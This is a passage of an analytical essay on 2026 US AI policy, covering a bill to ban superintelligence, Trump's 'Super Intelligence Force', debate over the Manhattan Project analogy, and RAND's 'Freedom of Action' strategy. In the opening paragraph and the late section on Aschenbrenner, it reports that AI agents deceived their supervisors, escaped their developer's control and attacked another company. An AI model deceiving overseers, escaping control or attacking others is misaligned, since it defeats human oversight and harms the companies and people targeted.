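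OpenAI's agents had already deceived their supervisors and attacked another company, so the bill could cover models that existed in 2026, depending on where the department set its thresholds. Its supporters might welcome that, since they want regulators to step in before anyone builds superintelligence. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but it could still restrict many existing models as well as hypothetical future ones.

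Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry, among others, had also objected that a mandatory American pause makes little sense without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to set limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reply to companies that prefer voluntary commitments, but it does not address China. Sanders addressed China by urging Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping, who was in Washington that week on a state visit.

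The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In the same speech, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. An executive order then required the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The government adopted this term for technology it already used every day within two weeks of a bill that would imprison people for building superintelligence.

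On 4 October, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on his social media platform (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also to take part (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

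The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that coordinates federal agencies, although its name sounds like a branch of the armed forces. Trump said it would keep the United States ahead in a technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, and would protect and improve American lives. He did not say what powers it had or who would oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it was to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

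Any authority the task force has seems to come from its members' existing jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair competition or deception, and Bessent's department administers sanctions. These powers are considerable when the members agree on how to use them. But the announcement did not give the task force money, laboratories or the right to give orders to companies, all of which General Groves had in the Manhattan Project.

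The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House had come to see AI largely as a matter of national security, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted. But he had also predicted that officials would respond by building something, and a committee with a broad list of people to consult is a much weaker response.

### Gibbons, Malmgren and Tooze on the comparison

Three writers assessed the Manhattan Project comparison that autumn and reached very different conclusions, partly because each was thinking of a different feature of the wartime project.

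In *AI is Trump’s Manhattan Project*, an article for the British website UnHerd, the economist Pippa Malmgren (2026) welcomed the Genesis Mission as the start of a scientific revolution. She argued that established science had become a source of dogma, and that Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, meant to take control of it from the bureaucracy. One of her examples was the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Other scientists ridiculed the idea until Barry Marshall, one of its two Australian discoverers, drank a broth containing the bacteria, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

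Marshall's story is a good example of scientific courage, but it weakens the comparison with the Manhattan Project. He succeeded as an outsider with a cheap experiment, whereas the bomb project relied on eminent physicists and on theory that most of them accepted. To get more discoveries like Marshall's, a government would probably give small grants to many people with unpopular ideas. The Genesis Mission's shared data and computers might help such people, which would be a reason to support the mission but would not justify its nickname.

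Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of others. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) cites the 2024 recommendation to Congress and Energy Secretary Chris Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" as examples of its use. Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds one of them instructive.

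An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this "sole authority" with the power of executives like Altman or Amodei, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans dislike the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. Gibbons sees the same unease about the power of AI executives.

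She acknowledges that the likeness has limits. A missile kills people directly within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people use it, for example, to attack infrastructure or make a biological weapon. That leaves time to act after a release, but no single decision can recall the model from everyone who has a copy. Chief executives also answer to boards, investors and courts, as Anthropic's lawsuits showed, while nobody can appeal against a nuclear launch. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats, a very different aim from Wright's.

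The historian Adam Tooze rejected the Manhattan Project comparison in an October column for the Financial Times, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. He thought the White House used it to make AI seem urgent and grave but also reassuring, because the story has brilliant scientists, a just war and a conscience-stricken hero in Oppenheimer. He pointed out that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation. Fears of human extinction, like those now discussed in Silicon Valley, came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, and he recommended Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* as a better guide to that period.

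His more important argument is that AI, unlike the Manhattan Project, is funded by business. The Manhattan Project was a model of industrial policy run by state experts, and it opened an era of government-funded university research that the Trump administration was now attacking. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, after research spending had shifted from the state to companies. The technology giants first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street and risky debt. AI's leading figures are therefore business people with enormous conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, listeners suspect them of protecting their market position.

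Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. That averages nearly $100 billion a year, or roughly $200 billion in today's money. Five technology companies expected to spend up to four times that annual average on infrastructure in 2026.

He understates the state's part in AI's origins, since DARPA and other public agencies paid for much of the early research. But he explains the politics of 2026 better than the other two do. A government that has paid for a technology can decide what to do with it, as Truman did, while one that hasn't must buy access, tax the owners, sue them or pass a law. American politicians tried or proposed most of these during the year.

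### RAND on keeping options open

In September the RAND Corporation published a strategy that avoided choosing between a race and a ban. According to a summary by Anthropic's Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND argues that nobody knows enough about the path to superintelligence to pick the best policy, so the United States should spend money now on being able to follow several. RAND calls this "Freedom of Action".

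The paper sorts the possible strategies into three families:

- Under coexistence, the country might lead AI development and suppress other programmes, develop superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare society through voluntary commitments, testing and plans for incidents.
- Under denial, it might seek a verified worldwide halt, or stop its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign projects. If everything else failed, it might build hardened settlements in which some people could survive.
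- Under acceleration, it would rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe along the way.

The choice depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can live together stably, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme by controlling technology.

This is a useful way to sort the proposals of the previous ten years. A Manhattan Project for AGI belongs with the first form of coexistence, and makes sense mainly if a decisive lead is possible and the winner can keep it. The Sanders–Casar bill is an attempt at a worldwide halt, which depends on countries being capable of restraint. Many supporters of each proposal have simply assumed that its conditions hold.

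RAND recommends that the government invest in safety research, in ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, in security agencies that can use AI, and in emergency plans. All of these would be useful under several of the strategies. But some options expire, which weakens any plan to keep them open. A pause is easier to arrange before a rival has the technology, and a country that waits for better evidence about a decisive lead may get that evidence when a rival takes such a lead. Clark, who works for one of the companies developing AI, thinks the United States has in practice chosen acceleration, and compares this to upgrading a car's engine while neglecting its brakes.

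### Scoring the government-project forecast

The forecast that the state would take over frontier AI can be tested against four markers. By early December 2026, none had clearly occurred in public.

| Marker | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A single programme | The leading developers still compete. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal agencies, not laboratories | Not met |
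| State ownership | A bill for a 50% stake, and talks about voluntary stakes of perhaps 1% to 5% | Not met |
| Imposed security | Companies follow government rules on classified networks, but there is no public requirement for clearances or secure sites across frontier research | Not met |
| State direction of research | The Pentagon tried to dictate how it could use a finished model. The September bill would let a new department block development | Not met |

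Even if one of the companies had quietly agreed to the kind of stake Trump discussed, the result for ownership would be the same, because a few per cent would not give the government control. Secret contracts could change the scores for security and direction. A single programme would be much harder to hide, because hundreds of well-known researchers would have to change employers or move.

Aschenbrenner's range of dates runs to 2028, and only the earliest part of it is nearly over. The forecasts from the prediction market and the 2025 workshop extend further, to 2029 and 2035. A score of zero out of four is therefore evidence against an early project, but only weak evidence about a later one.

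Aschenbrenner thought a frightening event would push officials into starting a government AI project. In July 2026, AI agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, which is the sort of event he had in mind, though not the worst. Congress received a bill to ban superintelligence, and the president appointed a task force and repeated that America was winning. Nobody in power responded by trying to merge the laboratories. A more lethal incident might still produce the reaction he predicted, but alarm alone evidently does not lead to a government project.

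Cheng and Katzke's forecast of gradual control without ownership was somewhat more accurate. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, though there is no public sign that it did. But Cheng and Katzke expected officials to supervise the companies more closely as the technology grew more dangerous, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards. He punished the company when it refused, and a judge blocked a large part of the punishment.

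Some of the workshop's participants came closest to predicting what happened. They had expected the government to acquire a finished system instead of leading the work. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted free use of a finished model and showed little public interest in deciding when development started and stopped.
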